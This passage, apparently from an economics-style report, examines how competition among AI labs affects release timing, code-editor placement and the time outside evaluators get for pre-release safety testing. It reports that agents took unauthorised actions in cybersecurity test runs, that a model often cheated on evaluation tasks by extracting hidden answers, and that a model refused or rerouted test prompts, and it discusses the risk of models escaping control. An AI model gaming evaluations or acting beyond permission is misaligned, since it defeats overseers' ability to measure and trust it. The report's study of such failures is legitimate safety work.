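After dividing both sides by r, the left side is gG′(Δ)/r, the long-run value of the extra capability the lab gains by waiting a little longer. The right side is G(Δ) − rF, the profit the lab gives up by waiting, minus what it saves by paying for the release later. Small improvements win few customers, so it makes sense to wait at first. Once the improvement is large, more capability adds less and less profit, and waiting stops being worthwhile.

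If safety work becomes more expensive, each release costs more, so the lab should release less often and make a bigger improvement each time. But the model treats safety work as a fixed cost, so the lab can't choose to do less of it, and assumes the work takes no time. Reducing that cost would save a lab money whether or not it had rivals. The result shows how safety costs affect release dates, which is almost the reverse of the claim that pressure over release dates reduces safety work.

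In their appendices, Zhang and colleagues extend their analysis to two identical competing labs, which decide each month whether to release their best internal model or keep selling the current one. The paper's demand estimates imply that labs have a strong incentive to leapfrog each other. A lab with 27% of the market would increase its share to 46% if it moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its equally matched rivals, which is about three and a half months of progress at the frontier. If it fell the same distance behind, its share would drop only to 14%.

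The results depend on the cost of a release, measured as a percentage of the leading labs' combined annual revenue. The table also includes a cartel, which chooses the release dates that maximise the two labs' joint profit, and a planner, who also counts the benefit to customers:

| Cost of a release | Releases a year by each competing lab | By each lab in a cartel | By each lab under a planner | Months from a rival's release to a lab's own |
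|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 6 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 | 5 |

When costs are between 1% and 3%, the labs never settle into a stable pattern because each lab's best choice keeps changing in response to the other's.

The cartel roughly shows what labs would do if they stopped competing. At a cost of 0.4%, each lab releases every three months in the cartel and every two months under competition. Competition shortens the gap by around a month at every cost in the table, which is a modest effect, although the game's monthly steps make the figure imprecise at low costs. The shorter gap would matter for safety if labs achieved it by cutting a month of testing, but they could also achieve it by releasing smaller improvements.

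The model also predicts that the two labs take turns and never release in the same month, but real labs don't space their releases so neatly. In the 116 weeks of data up to May 2026, Anthropic released eight frontier versions and its rivals released 22, or about one every five weeks. Anthropic's median release came a week after a rival's. If Anthropic had chosen its dates at random and rivals' releases hadn't clustered, the typical gap would have been nearly four weeks. The shorter gap may mean that Anthropic was responding to its rivals, or that all the labs were responding to something else at the same time, but eight releases are too few to tell.

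### Too little investment, or too much?

The planner releases more often than competing labs do at every cost in the table. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that labs invest too little overall in improving their models. When a lab improves a model, some of its extra profit is taken from rivals, which encourages it to invest more than is good for society. But customers also gain benefits they don't pay for, and the lab has no reason to count those. In their main comparison, the profit taken from rivals is 74% as large as these benefits to customers. With other estimates of labs' margins and customers' price sensitivity, the figure ranges from 15% to 89%.

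This calculation includes labs' profits, customers' benefits and the cost of computing power, but it leaves out harm to anyone else. For example, it would count a model that helped criminals attack hospitals as a gain if paying customers valued the model. Including such harm could reverse the conclusion. Using the 74% figure, labs would be investing too much if the expected harm from an improvement exceeded about a quarter of the benefit that customers receive but don't pay for. Across the other estimates, the threshold ranges from 11% to 85% of that benefit.

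## How placement in code editors affects model use

OpenRouter's customers change models by editing a name in their code, but in a code editor the vendor chooses which models to list and which one is the default, and an employer can turn a model off for its whole staff. If those decisions change which models developers use, labs have a reason to compete for good placement as well as on model quality.

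### From one lab's models to a long menu

GitHub first ran Copilot on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained for coding. It added a chat assistant in 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. When GitHub opened Copilot to other labs' models in October 2024, OpenAI's models still arrived slightly earlier. GitHub's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot* listed OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini as available immediately, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to follow over the next week and Gemini 1.5 Pro "in the coming weeks". Google had first shown Gemini 1.5 Pro that February, at least eight months before Copilot users got it.

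GitHub's list in May 2026 had 22 models, with nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Google, one from xAI and two that were fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models. Places on a list that long are hardly scarce, and a lab that has one tends to keep it. For each of the 18 models in its retirement table, GitHub suggests a replacement from the same lab.

One agreement with GitHub can also bring a lab's models to developers who never open a Microsoft editor, because Copilot works in JetBrains' editors, Apple's Xcode and Eclipse. Some of these developers have to update their Copilot plugin first. GPT-5.5, for example, needed a recent version of the plugin in each of those editors.

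### How quickly new models arrive

Copilot's menu changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. These are the dates on which GitHub announced models from the three largest outside suppliers:

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | | |
| 3 September | | | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 4 September | | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | |
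| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | | |
| 29 September | | GPT-6.1 Sol | |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | | |
| 26 October | | GPT-6.1 Terra | |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | | |
| 10 November | | | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 13 November | | | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 17 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | |

That makes fifteen models in eleven weeks. Microsoft added two of its own, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, on the last of those dates.

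The delay between a leading model's launch and its arrival in Copilot has nearly disappeared. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both arrived on the day Anthropic launched them, and Astra arrived a day after OpenAI's limited release. At the rate programming models lose share on OpenRouter, a lab loses about 1% of its starting share by waiting a day.

Offering a model in a code editor on the day of its release requires preparation. GitHub (2026) reported on launch day that Fable 5.2 had solved more tasks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with fewer steps, so GitHub's engineers must have had the model beforehand. A lab can do this work with GitHub while its own safety tests are still running, in which case the listing takes no time away from the tests. But the lab then has one more partner expecting the model on a set date, which could make a late postponement more awkward.

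GitHub lists every lab's models in Copilot promptly, so a lab that launches a week before another reaches Copilot's users a week earlier, with no further head start from Copilot. Being listed in Copilot therefore adds little to whatever pressure labs already feel to release early.

The release dates cluster. GitHub (2026) announced Opus 5.5 on the same day as two OpenAI models (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna now available*, GitHub, 2026). The following week, it added Sonnet 5.5 (GitHub, 2026) one day before GPT-6.1 Sol (GitHub, 2026), which came only a week after GPT-6 Sol. In four of Anthropic's five cases, a model from OpenAI or Google arrived on the same day or within the next two days. If Anthropic had picked weekdays at random, one or two such cases would have been normal.

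Chance or a shared calendar could still explain the clustering. Several of GitHub's other announcements on 17 November were timed for Microsoft's Ignite conference, which may also explain the date for GPT-6.2. If the labs were reacting to each other, they had only a day or two, which is enough time to launch a finished model but not to build one. So labs may have had models ready and chosen when to release them, which needn't involve less testing.

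### Switched on, or waiting for an administrator

In January 2026, a company's administrators had to enable GPT-5.2-Codex before staff could see it. Since July, GitHub has switched on new models automatically for business customers unless an administrator has turned off the general setting or blocked the particular model. GitHub applied the new rule to Astra in September, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) describes the same rule for Astra's successor.

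This change probably matters more to labs than another menu option would. Corporate users used to get access gradually, as administrators enabled each model, but now they can start soon after launch. The change also weakens one of the few checks that buyers have. Administrators who wanted to read the system card first could once leave the setting unchanged, but now they have to act before staff start using the model.

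Fable 5.2 is an exception because business administrators must turn it on themselves, according to GitHub's weekly summary (2026). The same sentence in the summary mentions the data retention that Anthropic requires for safety monitoring. So in mid-November, a company that hadn't changed its settings got OpenAI's newest model automatically but not Anthropic's, apparently because of that safety requirement.

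GitHub has a reasonable motive for this rule. Companies care who stores their code, and a vendor might well apply the same rule to any model that retains data, whatever the purpose. But Anthropic still loses a favourable default because of its safeguard. This is a fairly direct example of a code editor's terms creating competitive pressure on safety. The pressure affects a safeguard used after release, with no obvious effect on the release date or the testing before it. Anthropic's exemption for eligible companies is what one would expect from a lab under such pressure, though large customers could have asked for it even without Copilot's rule.

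GitHub could get a decent estimate of how much the default setting reduced use of Fable 5.2. Individual subscribers on the Pro+ plan have no administrator, so the administrator setting affects only business users. GitHub could calculate how far the model's use among businesses fell short of its use among individuals, then subtract the same gap for a model that was on for everyone.

### When Copilot chooses the model

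Automatic model selection became generally available to Copilot users in Visual Studio Code in December 2025. GitHub (2025) said at the time that the feature chose among models according to availability, and named three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic as examples. It chose only models that used at most one unit of a subscriber's allowance per request. By May 2026, nine models were eligible. Six were OpenAI's or built on OpenAI's models, two were Anthropic's and one was xAI's.

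Automatic selection mostly excluded the most capable models because it was limited to models that used no more than one unit per request. In May, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 used 15 units and one to GPT-5.5 used 7.5. A lab that rushed out a new flagship would not have gained automatic traffic with it. That traffic went to cheaper models, and because the router also considers the current health of each service, a lab with plenty of servers had an advantage over one that was short of them.

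Price doesn't explain why Google's models were left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally available and used one unit per request, the same as GPT-5.4, which was eligible. Whatever the reason, the exclusion shows how much discretion a vendor has. In May, users of Copilot's free student plan could use GPT-5.3-Codex only when the router selected it.

Developers who let Copilot choose the model can see which one answered by hovering over the response, but many presumably don't. A default could have a large effect on these users, and it could also work against safety. GitHub may route individual subscribers to "evaluation models" unless they opt out, and it warns that these models may do worse on security-related prompts.

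Newer features leave less of the choice of model to the developer. On 17 November, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot Fusion, which also picks a model for the user, to the web, mobile phones and the editor Visual Studio. Developers can also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents inside Copilot. Automatic selection within each agent uses only that lab's models, so choosing an agent amounts to choosing a lab.

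### What an experiment on search engines found

The best causal evidence on defaults comes from web search. In a field experiment with US desktop users, published in 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues required Google users to choose a search engine, and Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back. Among Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep using it.

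Very few people stayed with Google because switching was too much trouble, since removing that trouble had little effect. Inattention and inexperience with the alternative mattered more. Switching search engines takes only a few clicks, so this finding weakens the argument that a model picker makes placement worthless by letting users switch in two clicks.

Developers are probably less likely than search users to keep a default they dislike, though, because a coding agent that misunderstands a task can waste an afternoon, while a slightly worse search engine wastes a few seconds. A default probably matters when models are similar in quality, and much less when one is plainly better. The search experiment does not measure how much defaults matter in code editors.

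In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred the company from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He still allowed it to pay for placement. The ban was partly meant to keep Google from using such deals to extend its position in search to generative AI. The ruling binds only Google and concerns its consumer products, so it doesn't stop other labs from buying default or exclusive placement in a code editor.

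### Free and discounted models

Price was another way for a vendor to steer developers. Until June 2026, Copilot subscribers on paid plans could use GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Raptor mini, a fine-tuned GPT-5 mini, without using any of their allowance. All four were OpenAI's models or derived from them. A request to Opus 4.7 used 60 times as much of the allowance as one to xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. GitHub has since moved to usage-based billing and charges the lab's list price for recent models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which was added in October (GitHub, 2026). A lab that wants such a model to be cheap in Copilot now has to set a low list price.

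GitHub still separates models by plan. The basic Pro plan and the more expensive plans all include Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, which GitHub (2026) describes as a lower-cost model for everyday work. Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which GitHub (2026) recommends for complex work, start at Pro+. Pro also includes Google's faster model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which GitHub (2026) added three days after Carbon. Some paying Copilot users therefore can't use the flagship models that labs are most likely to race over, however early those models launch.

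Use of Grok Code Fast 1 surged on OpenRouter during its free launch period in August 2025. This surge doesn't show how much placement in code editors affects use, because the model was also new, and people use a model more when it's free. The surge also didn't secure xAI's position among developers. Eight months later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, as trying to catch up with its rivals in coding tools.

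Some people who were paid to use Bing for two weeks kept using it afterward, which suggests that a free period should have a lasting effect when the product is better than people had assumed. Developers who tried a free model and found it worse than Claude had no reason to keep using it once the offer ended.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

An editor can abruptly lose access to a model when the editor's owner changes, or even when people expect it to change. In spring 2025, reports circulated that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also cited a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic preferred to reserve for partners it expected to keep.

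Windsurf users could still access Claude with their own API key, but they had to pay Anthropic separately. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf then fell through. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, another start-up, bought the rest of the company, and Claude became available in the editor again.

Anthropic gave up its place in Windsurf, a popular code editor, to avoid strengthening a rival. Anthropic did not cite safety testing as a reason. The loss was more serious for Windsurf, which had no frontier model of its own to fall back on.

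### OpenAI and Cursor

In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. In June, days after its own stock-market debut, it chose to buy Cursor with shares, according to Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*. The two companies released Grok 4.5 together in July and made it available on every Cursor plan. The purchase closed on 14 August.

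Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. Its main reason was distrust. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. SpaceX now owned both companies.

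OpenAI also referred to Astra, which was about to launch. It wrote that as AI became more capable, the company had "a new level of accountability" for making sure that customers used the model within its terms. Astra's cyber capabilities made this accountability matter in practice. But OpenAI made the model available to Copilot's customers a week later, so it objected to this particular owner rather than to code editors in general.

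The lab also had commercial reasons to stop supplying Cursor. Supplying it helped a competitor's product keep its customers and gave a company with a record of distillation a steady stream of outputs. A lab with no concern for safety might have made the same decision. The contract allowed cancellation only during a limited window, which also forced the timing.

Musk responded that he "couldn't care less". Cursor co-founder Michael Truell was more conciliatory and said that the companies were talking. Within hours, Anthropic announced that it would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor, Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This was the opposite of how it had treated Windsurf, even though Cursor's new owner also had a competing lab. One difference is that Anthropic had a partnership with SpaceX. It also stood to gain work from developers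 who missed OpenAI's models.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) argued that OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to, because Cursor's owner now had its own frontier model and losing OpenAI's models would hurt it less than it would have in June. Developers had more to lose. European law lets cloud customers leave a provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, but it doesn't give them similar protection when the provider withdraws. It is also unsettled whether those rules cover access to AI models.

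The cutoff never took place. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirmed that the deal covers the GPT-6 family. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams, according to Constantin, and promised to invest more in its own safeguards.

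OpenAI's existing models stayed available in Cursor throughout, so there is no way to compare Cursor's usage with and without them. The closest comparison is Astra, which Copilot had from 4 September but which OpenAI withheld from its contract with Cursor until the December deal, 89 days later. The companies have the data to determine what developers did in those months. If they moved from Cursor to Copilot, or brought their own API keys to get Astra, that would show that they cared about the model more than the tool. If they stayed and used Claude or Grok instead, that would suggest that the editor strongly influences which models people use.

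### A prize worth racing for?

SpaceX already had a frontier lab when it paid $60 billion in shares for a coding tool, which is a reason to take placement seriously. The price also covered a successful business and its engineers, so it is an upper limit on what SpaceX thought the distribution was worth, and probably far above it. The $10 billion alternative doesn't isolate the value of distribution either, because it was payment for joint work.

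OpenAI's behaviour is harder to interpret. It kept its newest model out of Cursor for nearly three months, long enough for a typical frontier programming model on OpenRouter to lose more than half of its share, so it probably did not consider a place in Cursor indispensable. Yet it let its own deadline pass and then signed a new contract with a company it had just accused of breaking old ones. SpaceX accepted stricter terms to keep a competitor's models, even though it could have filled the menu with Grok. Both companies apparently thought developers would notice if the models were missing.

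That supports the view that a good model needs to be in the big editors, but it is much weaker evidence that labs must hurry to secure a place there. GitHub adds a new model from each major lab within about a day of launch and keeps the lab in the menu when it retires the old version. It would presumably have listed any of the autumn's models even if the lab had taken another month to release it. A lab that releases a month late loses that month's sales, as it would anywhere, but keeps its place in the menu.

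Because customers can switch models easily, a lab that releases late can recover with its next model, but it can also lose customers as soon as a better one appears. GitHub is making switching even easier with an experimental feature in Visual Studio Code that lets an agent run the same work on several models and summarise the results. These comparisons favour whichever model writes the best code at the time, and they wouldn't show that a lab had spent an extra month testing for dangerous capabilities.

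Default placement is a more plausible prize, because there are fewer defaults and inattentive users stay with them. But it would push labs towards earlier releases only if it went to whichever lab launched first. Copilot's automatic selection favoured models that were cheap and available, and SpaceX got its position in Cursor by buying the company. An owner can keep its own model as the default even when it briefly falls behind, so it should worry less about any single release date. Its rivals might feel more pressure, since they would need a clearly better model to persuade users to change the setting.

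Large companies can reduce the effect of either kind of default. Since September, GitHub's enterprise settings have let them choose any model as their default. A bank that chose its default based on the safety work described in system cards would be rewarding that work.

### Safety terms in the deals

The known terms of these deals apply after a model is released. OpenAI wants SpaceX to respect limits on the use of its models and their outputs. Anthropic requires data retention for its safety monitoring. GitHub uses its own filters to screen prompts and answers for harmful content on its standard models. None of these terms requires a lab to finish particular safety tests before its model can appear in an editor, although the contracts are private and could include such a requirement.

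The lab also places most of the duties on the editor. OpenAI was checking whether SpaceX could be trusted with Astra, and SpaceX had no comparable reason to ask how OpenAI had tested the model. An editor vendor would be well placed to ask. GitHub already tries new models before launch, and could request the lab's safety test results along with early access. The results it publishes from its own trials cover solving coding tasks, finding bugs and using fewer tokens, which are what its customers pay for.

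A vendor that required testing before listing a model would have to leave out a popular model until the lab complied. GitHub could probably do that for a few weeks without losing many users, because it offers many other models, but a smaller editor would risk losing users to Copilot.

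## How much testing models get before release

If labs are cutting safety work to reach customers sooner, testing periods should be getting shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Since then, outside testers have disclosed testing periods of three working days to about three weeks, with no steady decline. Little is known about how long the labs' own staff had for testing.

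### The claim about OpenAI

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models and that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but now sometimes had less than a week. The word "reckless" in its title comes from someone who was testing OpenAI's models at the time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) connects the story to a former OpenAI researcher's warning about an arms race.

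OpenAI told the newspaper that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations, but it did not accept that the tests were worse. When another journalist asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had updated within days of the report. The update was an odd defence, since the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

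GPT-4 is also an awkward baseline for comparing testing time. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long technical tasks, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. It then seems to have had no special access to new models for some time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Its access later resumed, so for METR at least, testing time didn't shrink gradually from months to days.

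### How long outsiders had

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that labs and evaluators had published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong. Most, however, come with a quotation from a system card or an evaluator's report. The government testers in the list are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

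| Model and release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | Under 1 week |
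| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US centre | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US centre | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The Financial Times's report fits o1-preview and GPT-4.5. But METR had two to three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI launched in the same month as the report, and three weeks with GPT-5. OpenAI gave METR a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July, received preliminary results on 1 August and launched the model on 7 August, so it had six days to act on those results. The report could still be right, because METR is only one outside group and the newspaper's sources also described what happened to OpenAI's own staff.

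Anthropic allowed some of the shortest testing periods. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as an appropriate minimum for most serious risks and testing methods. The labs may still have followed the code, since their own staff may have had longer to test.

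Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer access lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix tests that don't work and run them again. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there. But a long evaluation takes up the lab's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

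Suppose a lab extends an outside test of a programming model from 10 business days to 20, delaying an otherwise ready model by two weeks. At the rates estimated earlier from the OpenRouter data, the model would lose roughly 11% to 15% of its starting share. Giving testers access two weeks sooner would avoid that loss, but they would get a less finished model.

### What METR got in 2026

METR published summaries of its tests of five leading models between June and November 2026:

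| Model and date of summary | Access | METR's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | API, and a small amount of information from Anthropic | 38 hard software tasks and a research task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | API to the final version and to one without guardrails, full reasoning, questionnaire answers | METR's usual set of software tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | API for 10 business days with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers, an interview | Three research and reasoning tasks |
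| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | API for 10 business days | Five tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | API to an early version, questionnaire answers, an interview | Several, including a contest to train a small language model quickly |

Charnock and colleagues call the most basic access "black-box", meaning that evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers and sometimes its reasoning. With "white-box" access, they can also examine the model's internals and retrain it. METR's access in 2026 was mostly black-box, with some useful additions. For example, METR could use the version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails to see what the model could do for someone who had got past the filters.

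METR's access to Anthropic's models improved over the summer. It tested Mythos 5 with a minimal set of tasks meant to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to set one, and METR wrote that it would need to develop harder ones (METR, 2026). Before Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September, METR had ten business days with the model and much more information about it (METR, 2026). It then had another ten with Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Both periods were longer than the time METR had with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so its time with Anthropic's models has grown while the labs have continued to compete.

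METR's independence is limited, though. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for these tests, but could review and edit the summaries before METR signed off on them. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the summary for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) said this review changed none of its conclusions, but warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing periods and limited access.

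Some other testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several groups often share a single capped connection to the model, so a tester may run out of requests well before the testing period ends. The published periods therefore overstate how much testing some groups could do.

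### The model that Britain didn't get

The UK institute tested Mythos 5 but didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. The Financial Times said it was the first time a lab had withheld a major model from the institute before release, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no explanation.

One possible reason is that Anthropic was rushing to compete commercially, since OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra two days later. But METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic also gave access to comparable US organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic could presumably have let the UK institute test the model during the same two weeks.

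Security may be a better explanation. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that the institute had recently reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. Anthropic later paused some outside cybersecurity tests. It had also limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, although the institute had access to Mythos 5 under a similar limit.

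Whatever the reason, it doesn't seem to have applied to OpenAI, whose Astra system card includes the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. The break with Anthropic was apparently short, since the system card for its next model has a section on the institute's testing, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The institute could still have tested Mythos 5.1 after launch, but Ticong points out that an evaluator who finds a problem before launch can get the safeguards changed before customers have the model. Testing a public version can also be difficult. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it passed every prompt to Opus 4.8.

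### Late and missing system cards

In spring 2025, two large labs released important models without the usual safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card, its version of a system card, weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April, three days after the Financial Times report. The company said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

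GPT-4.1 is especially relevant to code editors because OpenAI built it for developers and at first sold it only through its API. OpenAI's argument was reasonable if the model added no new dangerous capabilities, but without a system card nobody outside the company could check that. A missing document doesn't prove that a lab skipped the tests. Google may have finished its tests in March and been slow to write them up.

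By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards for their leading models on launch day. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, came out with the model on 17 November. The cards are long, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages.

Some of the text still seems rushed. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI amended the card's alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training. It also added a warning that finding no failures in those tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning is important because OpenAI had introduced Astra as its most aligned model. The executive summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally gave their alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June, more than two weeks after launch.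 The error made the models look riskier than Anthropic believed, so it was probably accidental.

### Testing time and the release calendar

Anthropic released its leading public models on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) accompanied the November release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after the model described in its *GPT-6 Astra*. Ten business days, or two calendar weeks, is about a fifth of such an interval, and the EU code's 20 business days would take up between a third and two-fifths. A lab could fit 20 business days between flagship releases if it had a nearly finished model early enough.

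Testers have a much tighter schedule. Anthropic added five models to Copilot between 1 September and 9 November, one every 17 days on average, while other labs were also releasing models. METR sent Anthropic its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, the day after Opus 5.5 came out, so METR was probably working on both models at once. Even if every lab allowed four weeks for testing, an evaluator with a small staff would have to run several tests in parallel or turn some down.

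METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 also came 47 days before the model's release, which gave Anthropic time to fix problems, run its own tests or train it further. A lab that launched models as soon as they worked would probably not have waited that long. However, the version METR tested may have differed from the one customers got.

Even when testing dates are known, it is hard to tell whether a rival's release leads a lab to release its own model sooner. METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 must have started by 18 August, two weeks before Anthropic launched the model and 16 days before OpenAI launched Astra. Those dates would be the same whether Anthropic had always planned a two-week test or had planned a longer one and ended it early after learning about Astra.

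Labs and evaluators presumably agree on an end date when a test begins. If they published that date afterwards, anyone could check whether tests ended early more often when a rival was about to launch. METR's timeline for GPT-5 includes most of the necessary dates, but not OpenAI's original planned release date.

### Can a shorter test be good enough?

A lab could defend a short test by showing that the model differs only slightly from one evaluators have already examined. METR used this reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had two weeks of testing compared with three for GPT-5. METR had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, such as a model copying itself and operating beyond human control. It then judged that the new model was an incremental development of this kind.

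Each comparison with the previous model can look reassuring, though, even as small changes add up to a large one. Mowshowitz raises this concern about Anthropic's biological tests. He thinks Mythos 5.2's modest improvement probably didn't make the difference between safe and dangerous, but he doubts that the method would give advance warning of an improvement that did.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much more capable a new model is. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. Even versions with the same name can differ. In May 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview was first released, the UK institute tested a newer version of it. That version completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A test of an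 early version can therefore miss abilities that the released model has.

Information from the lab can also make up for a shorter test. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic told it, supplemented by three tasks of its own. The benchmark scores alone covered far more than METR could have tested in ten days. But this kind of assessment depends on the lab's honesty and the quality of the lab's tests, both of which an outside evaluator is supposed to check.

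Some evidence takes time to build up. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence on Mythos 5.1's alignment was somewhat weaker than its earlier evidence on Mythos 5 because its staff had used the new model less, though it didn't think this significantly changed its overall confidence. A lab that replaces its best model every ten weeks will often have this problem, and automated tests can only partly make up for the missing experience.

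For other problems, more days would help very little. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11 hours |
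| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. Cotra (2026) argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A lab could double its testing time and still not know whether its model might do so. This limits what testing periods can show about competitive pressure, because how much a cut from four weeks to two matters depends on whether the tests work.

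### Use before release

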